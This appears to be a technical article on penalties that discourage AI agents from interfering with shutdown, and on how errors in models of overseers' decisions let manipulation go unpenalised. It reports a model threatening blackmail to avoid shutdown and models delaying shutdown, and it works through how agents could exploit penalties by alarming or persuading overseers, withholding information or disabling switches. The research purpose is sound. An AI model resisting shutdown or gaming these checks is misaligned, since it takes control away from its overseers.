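# How errors in models of human decision-making distort penalties for interfering with shutdown

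## Shutdown penalties and the models of overseers they use

Designers use a shutdown penalty to discourage an artificial agent from changing the probability that its overseers, the people entitled to switch it off, will do so. To calculate the penalty, the agent has to predict what the overseers would have decided without its influence, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the agent's assumptions about how people make decisions. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent can be penalized for harmless acts but not for manipulative ones.

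### The shutdown problem

Many goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on, because it can achieve nothing more once it is off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent could prevent the press by blocking the button, but also by hiding behaviour that its overseers would dislike, offering misleading arguments, or making promises and threats. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot whose training rewards the time a person spends talking to it. Without touching a switch, the chatbot can steer the conversation so that the person never decides to leave.

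Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed. One condition is that the agent does not mind manipulating the button in itself. A shutdown penalty is meant to make that condition false by penalizing the manipulation itself.

Researchers still disagree about how much pressure agents have to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on may do harm, so an agent with any regard for human preferences should respond to it. Current systems mostly stop when told to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and gave seven models a tool for checking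 whether each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks, and it rose to 47.5% without the checking tool. In some responses, models confirmed that the request was genuine but put off stopping because work was unfinished.

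Those tests begin when the request arrives, so they measure obedience. A shutdown penalty concerns the earlier step, when the overseer is still deciding. Thorstad recounts an experiment closer to that step, in which the model Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment used one contrived scenario, so it doesn't measure how often such threats would occur in ordinary use.

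### The penalty and its baseline

Let p₀ be the probability that the overseers would shut the agent down if it did not influence them, and p₁ the probability given what the agent actually does. The shutdown penalty is then

penalty = λ × (p₀ − p₁)

when p₁ is lower than p₀, and zero otherwise. The agent maximises its task reward minus this penalty. The number λ (lambda), which the designers choose, sets how many units of reward a given fall in probability costs. As an illustration, take λ = 10 and an act that lowers the probability of shutdown from 0.60 to 0.35. The fall is 0.25 and the penalty 2.5. Designers who also wanted to stop an agent from provoking its own shutdown would charge for rises too. Thornley's definition calls for that. Thorstad's does not, on the ground that an agent about to cause a catastrophe may do well to encourage its overseers to stop it.

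Published work mostly covers the parts of this formula separately: when an agent should defer to a person, how to infer someone's values from their choices, and how to penalise an agent's influence on its surroundings. The penalty defined above combines them, and calculations made with it here are labelled "illustration".

Shutdown penalties take their general form from research on side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews methods that subtract from an agent's reward λ times its deviation from a baseline, which is the state of the world under some default course of action. The examples in that literature are mostly physical, such as a vase that the agent might break, whereas a shutdown penalty applies to changes in a person's decision. In both cases, λ is hard to choose. A shutdown penalty deters nothing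 if λ is too small, but the agent does very little if λ is too large, since almost any contact with overseers shifts their decision slightly. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go straight from idle to unsafe.

The choice of baseline causes more trouble. One candidate is the situation before the agent did anything, but this works badly for people because they change even when no one manipulates them, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Suppose an overseer is content on Monday to keep the agent running and on Tuesday reads about a fault in a similar system. If Monday's attitude is the baseline, the agent could persuade the overseer until the probability of shutdown fell back to Monday's level, without incurring a penalty. The "inaction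 baseline" avoids this. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines it as the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing. In this example, it is the decision the overseer would have made on Tuesday after reading the news, had the agent done nothing.

Once the agent has spoken to the overseer, nobody can observe what the overseer would have decided without hearing from it. The agent cannot observe the other probability, p₁, directly either, because it must compare its options before it takes any of them, and afterwards it sees only a single yes or no. The agent therefore has to estimate both probabilities from a human model, which is its set of assumptions about how a person's values, beliefs and errors produce decisions.

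An agent can also influence events by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway, where inaction probably means a crash. Similarly, an agent that stays silent when an overseer asks about a fault is withholding information, which Carey and Everitt list with threats and deception as the main ways a powerful agent might manipulate its way out of shutdown. The bare formula doesn't penalize this silence, yet it penalizes an honest report that reassures the overseer as much as an equally reassuring lie. Designers can include honest answers in the baseline so that the agent is penalized only for departing from honesty, but they then have to specify what an honest answer would have been and forecast its effect.

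### Three models of an overseer

The simplest human model is perfect rationality, which assumes that a person always picks the better option, however small the difference. Let U be how much better the overseer thinks it is to let the agent continue than to shut it down. A perfectly rational overseer shuts the agent down whenever U is negative and never when U is positive.

Noisy rationality allows for mistakes. A noisily rational person usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake. Someone choosing a supermarket queue may well join the slower of two similar ones, but will seldom stand behind twenty people when the next till has two. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, adopted this model for a person deciding whether to switch off a robot that can disable its own switch. In terms of shutdown, their rule is

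P(shutdown) = 1 / (1 + exp(U/β))

where exp is the exponential function and β, the noise level, is the size of the random error. When U is zero the overseer is indifferent and the probability is one half. When U equals β it is about 0.27, and when U is three times β it is about 0.05. If continuing is worse by three times β, it is about 0.95. As β shrinks towards zero the rule turns into perfect rationality. As β grows very large the decision approaches a coin toss, whatever the stakes.

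Many papers define β the other way round, as a measure of rationality. In *Impact of Attitude and Bounded Rationality on Collective Behavioral Transitions* (2026), for instance, β = 0 means random choice and a very large β means a person always takes the better option. The two measures are reciprocals, so a β of 4 in that paper is a β of 0.25 here.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026), which also uses the inverse convention, identifies two limits of the rule. First, with three or more options, the rule's exponential shape follows from a few consistency requirements, mainly that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. With only two options, any rising curve meets that requirement. Shutting down or not is a choice between two options, so the particular curve is an assumption. Second, choices reveal only the ratio of U to β. If U is measured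 in units a hundred times smaller, β grows a hundredfold and every prediction stays the same, so a stated noise level has meaning only once the units of U are fixed.

A biased person errs in a consistent direction. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the example of a doctor who sees asthma on a patient's chart and then discounts signs of heart failure. When asked the same question many times, a noisily rational person will tend to give the better answer more often, whereas a biased person may give the wrong answer more often. Most people who read a description of Linda, a former student activist, judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, though the first can't be more likely than the second.

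Horter and colleagues treat bias much like extra noise when they train language models on human judgements. They assume less rationality behind any judgement that looks biased, so that it counts for less, and the resulting models favoured biased answers less often. This approach is limited when forecasting a shutdown decision, because more noise only moves the forecast towards one half, whereas a bias can make the overseer almost certain to decide wrongly.

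### False penalties and missed manipulation

A false penalty is a penalty, or the part of one, that an act incurs only because the human model is wrong. For example, suppose an agent moves its weekly review from Thursday to Friday. Its human model assumes that overseers are more lenient on Fridays, so the agent predicts that the move will lower the probability of shutdown from 0.40 to 0.30. The actual overseers decide the same way on both days. With λ = 10, the agent receives a penalty of 1.0 even though the move influenced nobody. The penalty for honest reassurance described earlier is not false if the human model correctly predicts the reassurance's effect. In that case the penalty comes from the choice of baseline, and a better human model would not remove it.

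Missed manipulation is real improper influence on the shutdown decision that the human model does not capture. Carroll and colleagues mention that changing organ-donor forms from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations, because people tend to stay with the default. Suppose the agent lays out the review form so that "continue" is already ticked. The tick does not change how good it is to let the agent continue, so U stays the same, the noisy-rationality rule gives the same probability of shutdown as before, and the penalty is zero. If the tick actually lowers that probability from 0.40 to 0.25, the penalty should be 1.5 (again an illustration with λ = 10).

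False penalties make the agent less useful and may discourage it from routine contact with its overseers, including contact that would help them decide. Missed manipulation is probably worse, because optimisation makes it more likely. An agent that maximises reward minus penalty will tend towards acts whose influence its human model underrates, because those acts are penalised too little. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to exploit the error.

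Thornley doubts that training an agent against known tricks, one at a time, would give it a general aversion to manipulating the shutdown button. The agent might acquire only aversions to those specific tricks. A penalty on the forecast change in the overseer's decision does not depend on a list, so it can, in principle, cover tricks that nobody has thought of. This is the main attraction of the approach, but the penalty covers only tricks whose effects on the overseer the human model can predict. Researchers call a difference between the model and the actual person misspecification, and more data will not necessarily correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of misspecification to future work.

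### Soft penalties and constraints

The penalty described so far is soft, meaning that a large enough gain outweighs it. The penalty never exceeds λ times the baseline probability of shutdown. With λ = 10 and a baseline probability of 0.60, for example, the maximum penalty is 6, which applies when the agent reduces the probability of shutdown to zero. If doing so would bring in 7 units of task reward, the agent would still gain 1 unit overall. Thornley raises the same worry about aversions learned in training. Such an aversion may hold in every training case but fail in deployment, when the agent meets an opportunity far larger than any before. Designers can raise λ, but this increases every false penalty in proportion.

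A constraint rules out certain acts, however much reward they would bring. Carey and Everitt propose an agent that maximises its reward only among policies that meet three conditions: it always shuts down on request, shutting it down does no harm in expectation, and its overseer is certain to be "vigilant". A vigilant overseer requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they are better off with the agent stopped. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, the difficulty is that the second and third conditions refer to the overseer's true values. Designers who knew those values could build an agent to serve them directly and would have much less need of instructions.

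A less demanding constraint would cap the predicted fall in the probability of shutdown, at 0.05 for example. In any one task, the cap and the penalty can have the same effect, since, as Lindner and colleagues note, each λ corresponds to an implied set of constraints. When circumstances change, their effects differ. Under a fixed λ, a larger reward can justify more manipulation, while the cap stays fixed. But the cap relies on the same human model. With the errors in the illustrations above, it would forbid the Friday review and allow the pre-ticked form.

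## A worked shutdown penalty with a wrong model of the overseer

Suppose an agent schedules repairs for a city's buses, and its overseers meet every morning to decide whether to shut it down for the day. This example calculates the penalty when the agent's model of the overseers is wrong in one respect at a time. The probabilities are calculated from the noisy-rationality rule, not measured in an experiment. U and β have the same meaning as before, and λ is again 10. The agent expects 6 units of task reward from a day's work, and nothing if the overseers shut it down.

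This morning U is −1, so the overseers think it slightly better to shut the agent down. Their true noise level is 2, so they shut it down with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/2)), or 0.62, and let it run against their own judgement with probability 0.38. The agent's designers assume a noise level of 0.5, which would make the overseers more consistent and raise the probability of shutdown to 0.88.

### A forecast baseline and a known response

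The agent may know p₁, the probability of shutdown after a given act, much better than it knows the baseline p₀. Over several hundred mornings, it can count how often the overseers shut it down after a short report, a long one, or no report at all. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it has no such record for p₀. Mornings without a report don't provide one, because by then the overseers have dealt with the agent for months. The agent therefore has to get p₀ from the human model, even if it can estimate p₁ from experience.

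Suppose those months of contact have changed nothing, and the true baseline is 0.62. In the agent's records, the overseers shut it down on 62% of the mornings when it sends no report. The human model, with β at 0.5, predicts a baseline of 0.88. The penalty counts the gap of 0.26 as influence, so the agent incurs a false penalty of 2.6 for doing nothing.

The agent can shrink this penalty by making the forecast come true. Each 0.01 that it adds to the real probability of shutdown lowers its expected task reward by 0.06 and its penalty by 0.10. If alarming the overseers takes no effort, the agent gains by doing so until the probability reaches 0.88. Designers can't remove this incentive by choosing a smaller λ without also removing the deterrent against interference. Even with a correct baseline, lowering the probability by 0.01 raises the agent's expected reward by 0.06, so the penalty discourages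 interference only if λ is above 6. But when the forecast is too high, any λ above 6 also gives the agent a reason to raise the real probability to match it.

If the noise levels are swapped, so that the overseers' true level is 0.5 and the designers assume 2, the real baseline probability of shutdown is 0.88 and the forecast is 0.62. The agent can persuade the overseers until the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62 without any penalty, although a correct model would have imposed a penalty of 2.6. The agent stops at 0.62 because the penalty applies below that point.

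A two-sided penalty, which counts rises as well as falls, makes the second case worse. Doing nothing now incurs a penalty of 2.6, because the real probability of shutdown is above the forecast. The agent can eliminate that penalty by persuading its overseers until the probability falls to 0.62. Each 0.01 reduction gains it 0.06 in task reward and cuts the penalty by 0.10. Even an agent with nothing to gain from staying on would manipulate its overseers to reduce the penalty. A two-sided penalty rewards steering towards a wrong forecast whether it is too high or too low, whereas a one-sided penalty does so only when it is too high.

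Research on side effects offers an argument for penalizing changes in both directions. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalized simulated agents for changing their own ability to earn a set of randomly generated rewards. In one of their five small grid worlds, the episode ended in shutdown unless the agent disabled its off-switch within two steps. An agent penalized only for losing ability disabled the switch, because staying on increased its ability, while an agent penalized for changes in either direction left the switch alone. This result doesn't apply to a penalty on the probability of shutdown, because disabling a switch lowers that probability and a one-sided penalty already counts decreases. Designers who want a two-sided penalty to stop agents from provoking their own shutdown have to weigh that aim against the steering incentive.

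The GreaterWrong entry *low impact* lists a related failure, "stasis incentives", in which an agent edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken no action after receiving its task. That agent has a correct idea of the baseline and is covering up the effects of its own work. An agent with a wrong forecast has a reason to interfere with people even before it has had any effect to cover up.

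Forecasters face a similar temptation when their forecasts can influence events. A "strictly proper scoring rule" scores forecasters so that they expect to do best by stating their honest probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that such rules generally stop rewarding accuracy once the forecast affects the outcome. Some rules can still bring forecasts arbitrarily close to accurate when an event has two outcomes, but there is no such guarantee for three or more. Shutdown has two outcomes, but that guarantee applies to rules that score the forecast itself, whereas a shutdown penalty scores the agent's behaviour against a forecast. An accurate forecaster would therefore help only by making the forecast right.

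*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a forecaster so that the consequences of its forecasts never affect its training. The forecaster learns from a fixed body of data, and no reward depends on what people do after reading its output. A baseline from such a forecaster should not reflect any attempt to influence the overseers. It could still be wrong because of too little data or a mistaken model, and the paper's definition of "honest" allows for such mistakes. The penalty applies to a separate agent, which would gain from a wrong baseline in the ways just described.

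### The same model for both forecasts

Designers can avoid penalizing inaction by using the same human model to forecast both probabilities. Turner and colleagues use a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each act with doing nothing from the present moment on. If the agent does nothing, the two forecasts are equal and the penalty is zero, however inaccurate the model is. The agent also has no difference between the forecasts to reduce by influencing people.

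An error that adds the same amount to both forecasts cancels out. Suppose the agent sends a report that raises U from −1 to +1. At a noise level of 2, the probability of shutdown falls from 0.622 to 0.378, a fall of 0.245 when calculated before rounding. A model that overstates both probabilities by 0.10 forecasts 0.722 and 0.478, so the fall is the same. No model can overstate every probability by 0.10, though, because a probability of 0.95 would become 1.05.

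A constant error in the estimate of the overseers' opinion doesn't cancel in the same way. If the model puts U one unit too low, it treats a rise from −1 to +1 as a rise from −2 to 0. At a noise level of 2, this makes little difference: the forecast fall is 0.231 instead of 0.245. At a noise level of 0.5, the forecast fall is 0.482 instead of 0.762. The agent therefore needs a more accurate estimate of the overseers' opinion when their decisions are less noisy.

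A wrong noise level does more damage, because it changes how steeply the probability of shutdown, p, falls as U rises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out this steepness for a noisily rational person. For shutdown, it is p(1 − p)/β, where β is the noise level. When the overseers are undecided, p is one half and falls by 0.125 per unit of U at a noise level of 2, but by 0.5 per unit at a noise level of 0.5. A model that assumes a noise level of 0.5 when the true level is 2 therefore exaggerates the effect of a small shift in opinion fourfold.

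When overseers are far from indifferent, the same model makes the opposite error. It predicts that they are almost certain to shut the agent down whether they think shutdown is better by 4 units or by 2, so it predicts almost no effect from moving them between the two. Real overseers with a noise level of 2 are 88% likely to shut the agent down at 4 units and 73% likely at 2. The penalties in this table use λ = 10.

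| Change in U | Real fall (β = 2) | Forecast fall (β = 0.5) | Correct penalty | Actual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | 0.245 | 0.762 | 2.45 | 7.62 |
| −2 to 0 | 0.231 | 0.482 | 2.31 | 4.82 |
| −4 to −2 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| +2 to +4 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 1.50 | 0.18 |

For small shifts, the model overstates the agent's influence when U is within about 1.4 units of zero and understates it when U is farther away. The bottom row matters because overseers are often fairly satisfied with an agent that they keep running. At U = +2 they would still shut it down on 27% of mornings, and the agent can cut that to 12% while incurring almost no penalty.

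The wrong model's effect on the agent's behaviour depends on what an act achieves besides avoiding shutdown. If a message only helps to avoid shutdown, the wrong model distorts the expected gain and the penalty by the same factor, so with 6 units at stake and λ at 10, the agent does not send it under either model. If the message also earns 0.5 units of task reward directly, and moves U from −4 to −2, the agent would lose 0.10 overall under the correct model. Under the wrong one it expects to gain 0.43, so it sends the message. The error can also stop the agent from sending a report near the overseer's point of indecision. If the report earns 2 units directly and moves U from −1 to +1, the agent would gain 1.02 overall under the correct model, but under the wrong one it expects to lose 1.05 and withholds the report.

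Designers could easily choose a wrong noise level. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that earlier work on learning from human behaviour often set the parameter to 1 by default, or to some other fixed value for every kind of judgement. But the noise depends on the task. They asked seven people to compare pairs of routes and to steer along a route using controls that slipped. Fitting the noise level helped with the steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which were close to optimal. In one simulation they assumed a hundredfold difference in noise between comparisons and demonstrations, with emergency stops halfway between on a logarithmic scale. These assumed values don't show how noisy real shutdown decisions are, but they suggest that a level fitted to overseers' ratings of reports might not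 suit their decisions about stopping the agent.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated the noise level by asking people to pursue a goal the researchers already knew. That is hard to arrange for overseers with goals of their own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the noise level cannot be identified without a known goal of this kind, so watching more of the overseers' ordinary decisions may not be a substitute.

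Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of assuming too little rationality, because a robot that assumes too much will read people's mistakes as evidence of what they want. But when the model is used to forecast influence, assuming too little rationality can make it underestimate the agent's effect on the overseers. If the true noise level is 0.5 and the designers assume 2, the report that moves U from −1 to +1 lowers the probability of shutdown by 0.762, but the model predicts a fall of only 0.245. Across all possible shifts in U, this model can underestimate the fall by up to 0.55, compared with 0.27 if the two noise levels are swapped. In this example, designers who mainly fear missing manipulation would do better to assume that the overseers are more consistent than they are. The choice is less clear if the agent also has to infer U from the overseers' behaviour, because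 the original advice applies to that inference.

Subtracting one forecast from another can also cancel real effects. The version of the agent in *Conservative Agency* that learned by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings, failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch, and it valued the two options almost equally. In a simplified calculation with the paper's settings, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. A persuasive agent could avoid a penalty in the same way if its baseline assumes that it will stay silent today and persuade the overseers tomorrow. The version that passed the test looked nine steps ahead and had a perfect model of the grid world, but nobody has a perfect model of a group of overseers.

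### A cue that sways the overseers

Suppose next that the overseers' noise level is 1, that the model has this value right, and that U is −1. The probability of shutdown is 0.73. The agent then puts a green header on its daily summary. The colour is unrelated to the buses, and the overseers' opinion of the agent stays at −1, but the header makes them decide as if it were +1. The probability of shutdown falls to 0.27, so the penalty should be 4.6. As with the pre-ticked form, the forecast from a model without this bias does not change. It stays at 0.73, so the penalty is zero.

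Carey and Everitt use an even simpler case to test earlier methods for making an agent indifferent to whether people ask it to stop. A person is equally likely to want shutdown or not. Without manipulation, they ask for shutdown exactly when they want it, but after manipulation they may fail to ask. Under two of the methods, the agent chooses a policy that serves the person no better than shutdown would. A shutdown penalty would fail on this case too if it were calculated from a human model in which people always ask for what they want. The predicted probability of a shutdown request would be one half whatever the agent did, so the agent would receive no penalty for manipulation.

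Raising the noise level can't make up for the missing bias, since it would only move the forecast from 0.73 towards one half, and it would also make other forecasts worse. Suppose the designers know that U was −1 on a long run of past mornings and fit β to the decisions, without noticing the colour of the header. If the header was green on a quarter of those mornings, the overseers shut the agent down on 62% of all the mornings, and the best-fitting noise level is about 2.1, twice the true one. If it was green on half of them, the overall shutdown rate is exactly 50%. The fitted model then predicts a 50% chance of shutdown whatever the value of U, so no act incurs a penalty.

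Experiments on inferring people's goals also show that modeling people as noisy is a poor substitute for modeling some of their biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several biases and compared a default noise level, a fitted one, and a correct model of the bias. Fitting helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, or when they attended only to the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help when they were too optimistic about good outcomes, as overseers who underrate the chance of a fault would be. The fitted level often did much worse than the correct model. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that the harm from treating biased people as merely noisy greatly exceeded the differences between biases. Both studies measured how well a robot learned what people wanted, and neither forecast shutdown decisions. But the agent needs an estimate of U, and an error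 in that estimate would carry over into the penalty.

A model can also contain a bias that the overseers don't have, like the leniency on Fridays in the earlier example. Suppose the overseers ignore colour, but in the model a green header is worth 2 units to them. The city changes its house style to green and the agent follows it. The model forecasts a fall from 0.73 to 0.27, and the agent incurs a false penalty of 4.6. To avoid it, the agent would have to keep the old colour or find another way to offset the change in the forecast.

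An imagined bias can also hide manipulation if the agent compares a forecast baseline with recorded responses. Suppose the header was green before the agent arrived. The model then puts the baseline at 0.27 when the true value is 0.73, so the agent can use any method to lower the real probability to 0.27 without a penalty.

Recorded responses have an advantage when the bias is real. If the agent has used both colours on many mornings, its records will show 73% and 27%, even though nobody knows why. A penalty that takes p₁ from these records and has a correct baseline will include the full fall of 0.46. Designers lose this protection against biases missing from the model if they switch to forecasting both probabilities with one model to stop the agent from steering people towards a wrong baseline.

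### Honest information and a perfect model

Some of the penalties in this example would remain even if the human model were perfect. For example, the overseers with a noise level of 2 might think that letting the agent continue is 1 unit worse than shutting it down, because of a fault that engineers have already repaired, when continuing is really 1 unit better. If the agent sends them the accurate test results, U rises from −1 to +1. With a correct model, the agent incurs a penalty of 2.45 for telling the truth. With the model that assumes a noise level of 0.5, the penalty is 7.62. Of that, 5.17 is a false penalty, and the other 2.45 comes from the definition of the penalty.

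This part of the penalty is larger when the overseers are more capable. With a noise level of 2, the test results raise the chance that the overseers make the better choice from 0.38 to 0.62. With a true level of 0.5, they raise it from 0.12 to 0.88, and the correct penalty is 7.62. With perfectly rational overseers, they would raise it from 0 to 1, and the penalty would be the maximum of 10. The penalty is ten times the increase in this chance, so it is the strongest deterrent when the information would most improve the overseers' decision.

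A two-sided penalty discourages the agent from reporting bad news in the same way. If the overseers are content at U = +1 and the agent discovers a fault that should lower U to −1, reporting it raises the probability of shutdown by 0.245. The agent already loses 1.47 in expected task reward by reporting, and a two-sided penalty increases that loss by 2.45.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, found a similar problem from a more general starting point. They define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing, and they assume complete knowledge of how those preferences develop. One of the eight objectives they compare forbids all such influence. In most of their examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. They also note that the same influence, described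 by the same mathematics, can seem objectionable or welcome depending on the story attached to it. The shutdown penalty has this limitation too, since it penalizes an honest report as much as an equally reassuring lie.

The penalty may even favour the more deceptive of two messages. Suppose the overseers ask the bus agent a question. A complete and honest answer would lower the probability of shutdown by 0.245, while a selective one that hid a current fault would lower it by 0.10. The penalties are 2.45 and 1.00. Changing λ scales both equally, so the misleading answer still has the smaller penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant that pays for the total mass of its waste, whether toxic or harmless, and so has reason to choose a process that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste.

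The agent may also undo the effect of an honest answer. If the baseline is a world in which it never acted, it can send the test results, let the probability fall to 0.38, and then invent a new worry that brings the probability back to 0.62. This lowers its expected task reward by 1.47 and its penalty by 2.45. Researchers call this offsetting. An example from *low impact* is an agent that cures cancer and then keeps the number of deaths each year unchanged. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that an agent judged against this baseline should reverse its past actions as far as possible, whatever harm the reversal does. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive because the invented worry comes after the honest answer and can't cancel the penalty for it, so the agent incurs the 2.45 penalty for answering.

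### A limit with a small tolerance

Now suppose the designers replace the penalty with a constraint that caps the forecast fall in the probability of shutdown at 0.05. Small modelling errors then become harmless. If an act has no real effect but the model forecasts a fall of 0.03, the agent would have lost 0.3 under the penalty but loses nothing under the constraint.

Larger errors have more drastic effects. The constraint allows the probability of shutdown to fall at most 0.05 below the forecast baseline. If that baseline is 0.88 but the recorded response to silence is 0.62, doing nothing counts as a fall of 0.26 and is forbidden. The agent can comply only by raising the real probability to at least 0.83, so it has to alarm its overseers. If the noise levels are swapped, the forecast baseline is 0.62 and the true baseline is 0.88. The agent may then lower the real probability to 0.57, a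 fall of 0.31 despite the limit of 0.05.

If the same model supplies both forecasts, doing nothing is always permitted, but the model's error can forbid acceptable actions near the point of indecision. A short, accurate update that moves U from −1 to −0.7 lowers the real probability of shutdown by 0.036, which is within the limit. The model that assumes a noise level of 0.5 forecasts a fall of 0.079, so the update is forbidden. Further from the point of indecision, a message that moves U from −4 to −2 is permitted because the forecast fall is only 0.018, although the real fall is three times the limit. Starting from −4, the agent could raise U to about −1.5 and lower the real probability by 0.21.

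Even with a perfect model of the overseers, the constraint would still restrict honest information. The test results that move U from −1 to +1 stay within a limit of 0.05 only if the overseers' noise level is about 10 or more, and at that level the overseers would hardly respond to the results. Under the soft penalty, the agent would still send the results if doing so helped its task enough.

The tolerance also adds up if it applies separately to each act. Starting from 0.62, twelve acts that each lower the probability by 0.05 would bring it down to 0.02, and every one of them would comply. The soft penalty avoids this problem because it applies to every step. Designers could instead limit the agent's total influence since it was switched on, but they would then have to estimate what the overseers would have decided if it had never acted. They could also require every act to stay within the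 limit under several human models. Using noise levels of both 0.5 and 2 would block the message that moves U from −4 to −2, but it would still forbid the short, accurate update.

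## The off-switch game with an overseer who makes mistakes

A penalty for interfering with shutdown is meant for an agent that would otherwise gain by staying on. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues models an agent that may not need a penalty, because it already has a reason to let an overseer stop it. The strength of that reason depends on the agent's model of human decision-making. If the model is wrong, the agent can bypass an overseer whose decision would have helped.

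### The incentive to wait

A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the overseer, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the overseer to either allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off. The action is worth U to the overseer, whether or not the robot asks first, and having the robot off is worth zero. The overseer knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's goal is the best outcome for the overseer, and it places no separate value on staying on.

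Let π(U) be the probability that the overseer lets the robot go ahead, which is one minus the probability of shutdown. If the robot waits, the overseer gets U with probability π(U) and zero otherwise. Averaged over the robot's beliefs, waiting is therefore worth E[π(U)U], where E stands for the expected value. Acting at once is worth E[U] and switching off is worth zero. The incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the better of those two:

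Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot waits when Δ is positive, which can happen only if the overseer's decision depends on U. If the robot were instead switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of E[U], which never exceeds the better of acting and switching off.

Theorem 1 in the paper covers a perfectly rational overseer, who stops every harmful action and no beneficial one. Waiting for this overseer keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so Δ is never negative. Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 4 and waiting has an expected value of 7, so Δ is 3, the expected harm that the overseer prevents. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, Δ would shrink to 0.1, but it would stay above zero as long as the robot thought the action could be either beneficial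 or harmful.

A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the overseer. If it is sure that U is +10, waiting is worth 10 × π(10), which is less than 10 unless the overseer is certain to agree. If it is sure that U is −10, it does best to switch itself off, because an overseer who makes mistakes might allow the action. Corollary 1 states that a robot certain of the overseer's values waits only if the overseer is rational, so even one mistake in a thousand is enough to stop it from waiting.

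Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always a fault. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and would learn very little from the toddler's decisions, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot would treat a competent adult the same way. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that has a settled goal and expects no useful correction from people has a reason to make them less likely to override it. The argument excludes agents that are truly uncertain of their goals, which prefer to defer if their uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are rational enough.

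### Uncertainty against noise

Theorem 2 covers the cases in between, where the robot is uncertain and the overseer makes mistakes. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π′(U), the slope of π, is how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. A correction happens when the overseer overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action with a positive mean or allowing one with a negative mean.

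The formula comes from an identity for normal distributions, E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. Subtracting the larger of μ and zero gives Δ. If μ is positive, the terms in μ combine to −μ times the probability that the overseer stops the robot. If μ is negative, they leave μ times the probability that the overseer lets it proceed. Both equal −|μ| × Pr(correction), which would be the expected loss from corrections if they were independent of U. The σ² term is the gain from their dependence on U. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the overseer's responsiveness to U.

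For a noisily rational overseer, the slope is π(1 − π)/β, the same quantity that determined the forecast influence in the bus example. Evaluating the integral shows that the robot gains by waiting exactly when β is below σ²/(2|μ|). The amount of overseer noise the robot should tolerate therefore rises with its uncertainty and falls as its opinion of its own plan improves.

Suppose μ = 1 and σ² = 2, so the break-even noise level is 1. If the overseer's noise level is 0.5, Δ is 0.399 − 0.274 = 0.125, and the robot should wait. If it is 2, Δ is 0.214 − 0.389 = −0.175, and the robot should act. If the designers assume a noise level of 2 when it is really 0.5, the robot will bypass an overseer it should have consulted. In the bus example, the same mistake made the model underestimate how far a report would move undecided overseers. An agent that uses one human model for both purposes would therefore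 bypass its overseers too readily and be penalized too little for persuading them.

Designers could try to make up for this by giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence warrants, since that raises Δ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation in which the robot received a noisy reading of each customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of the reading. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

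The game also leaves out other ways of learning about U. The paper acknowledges that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### An overseer who is right with a fixed probability

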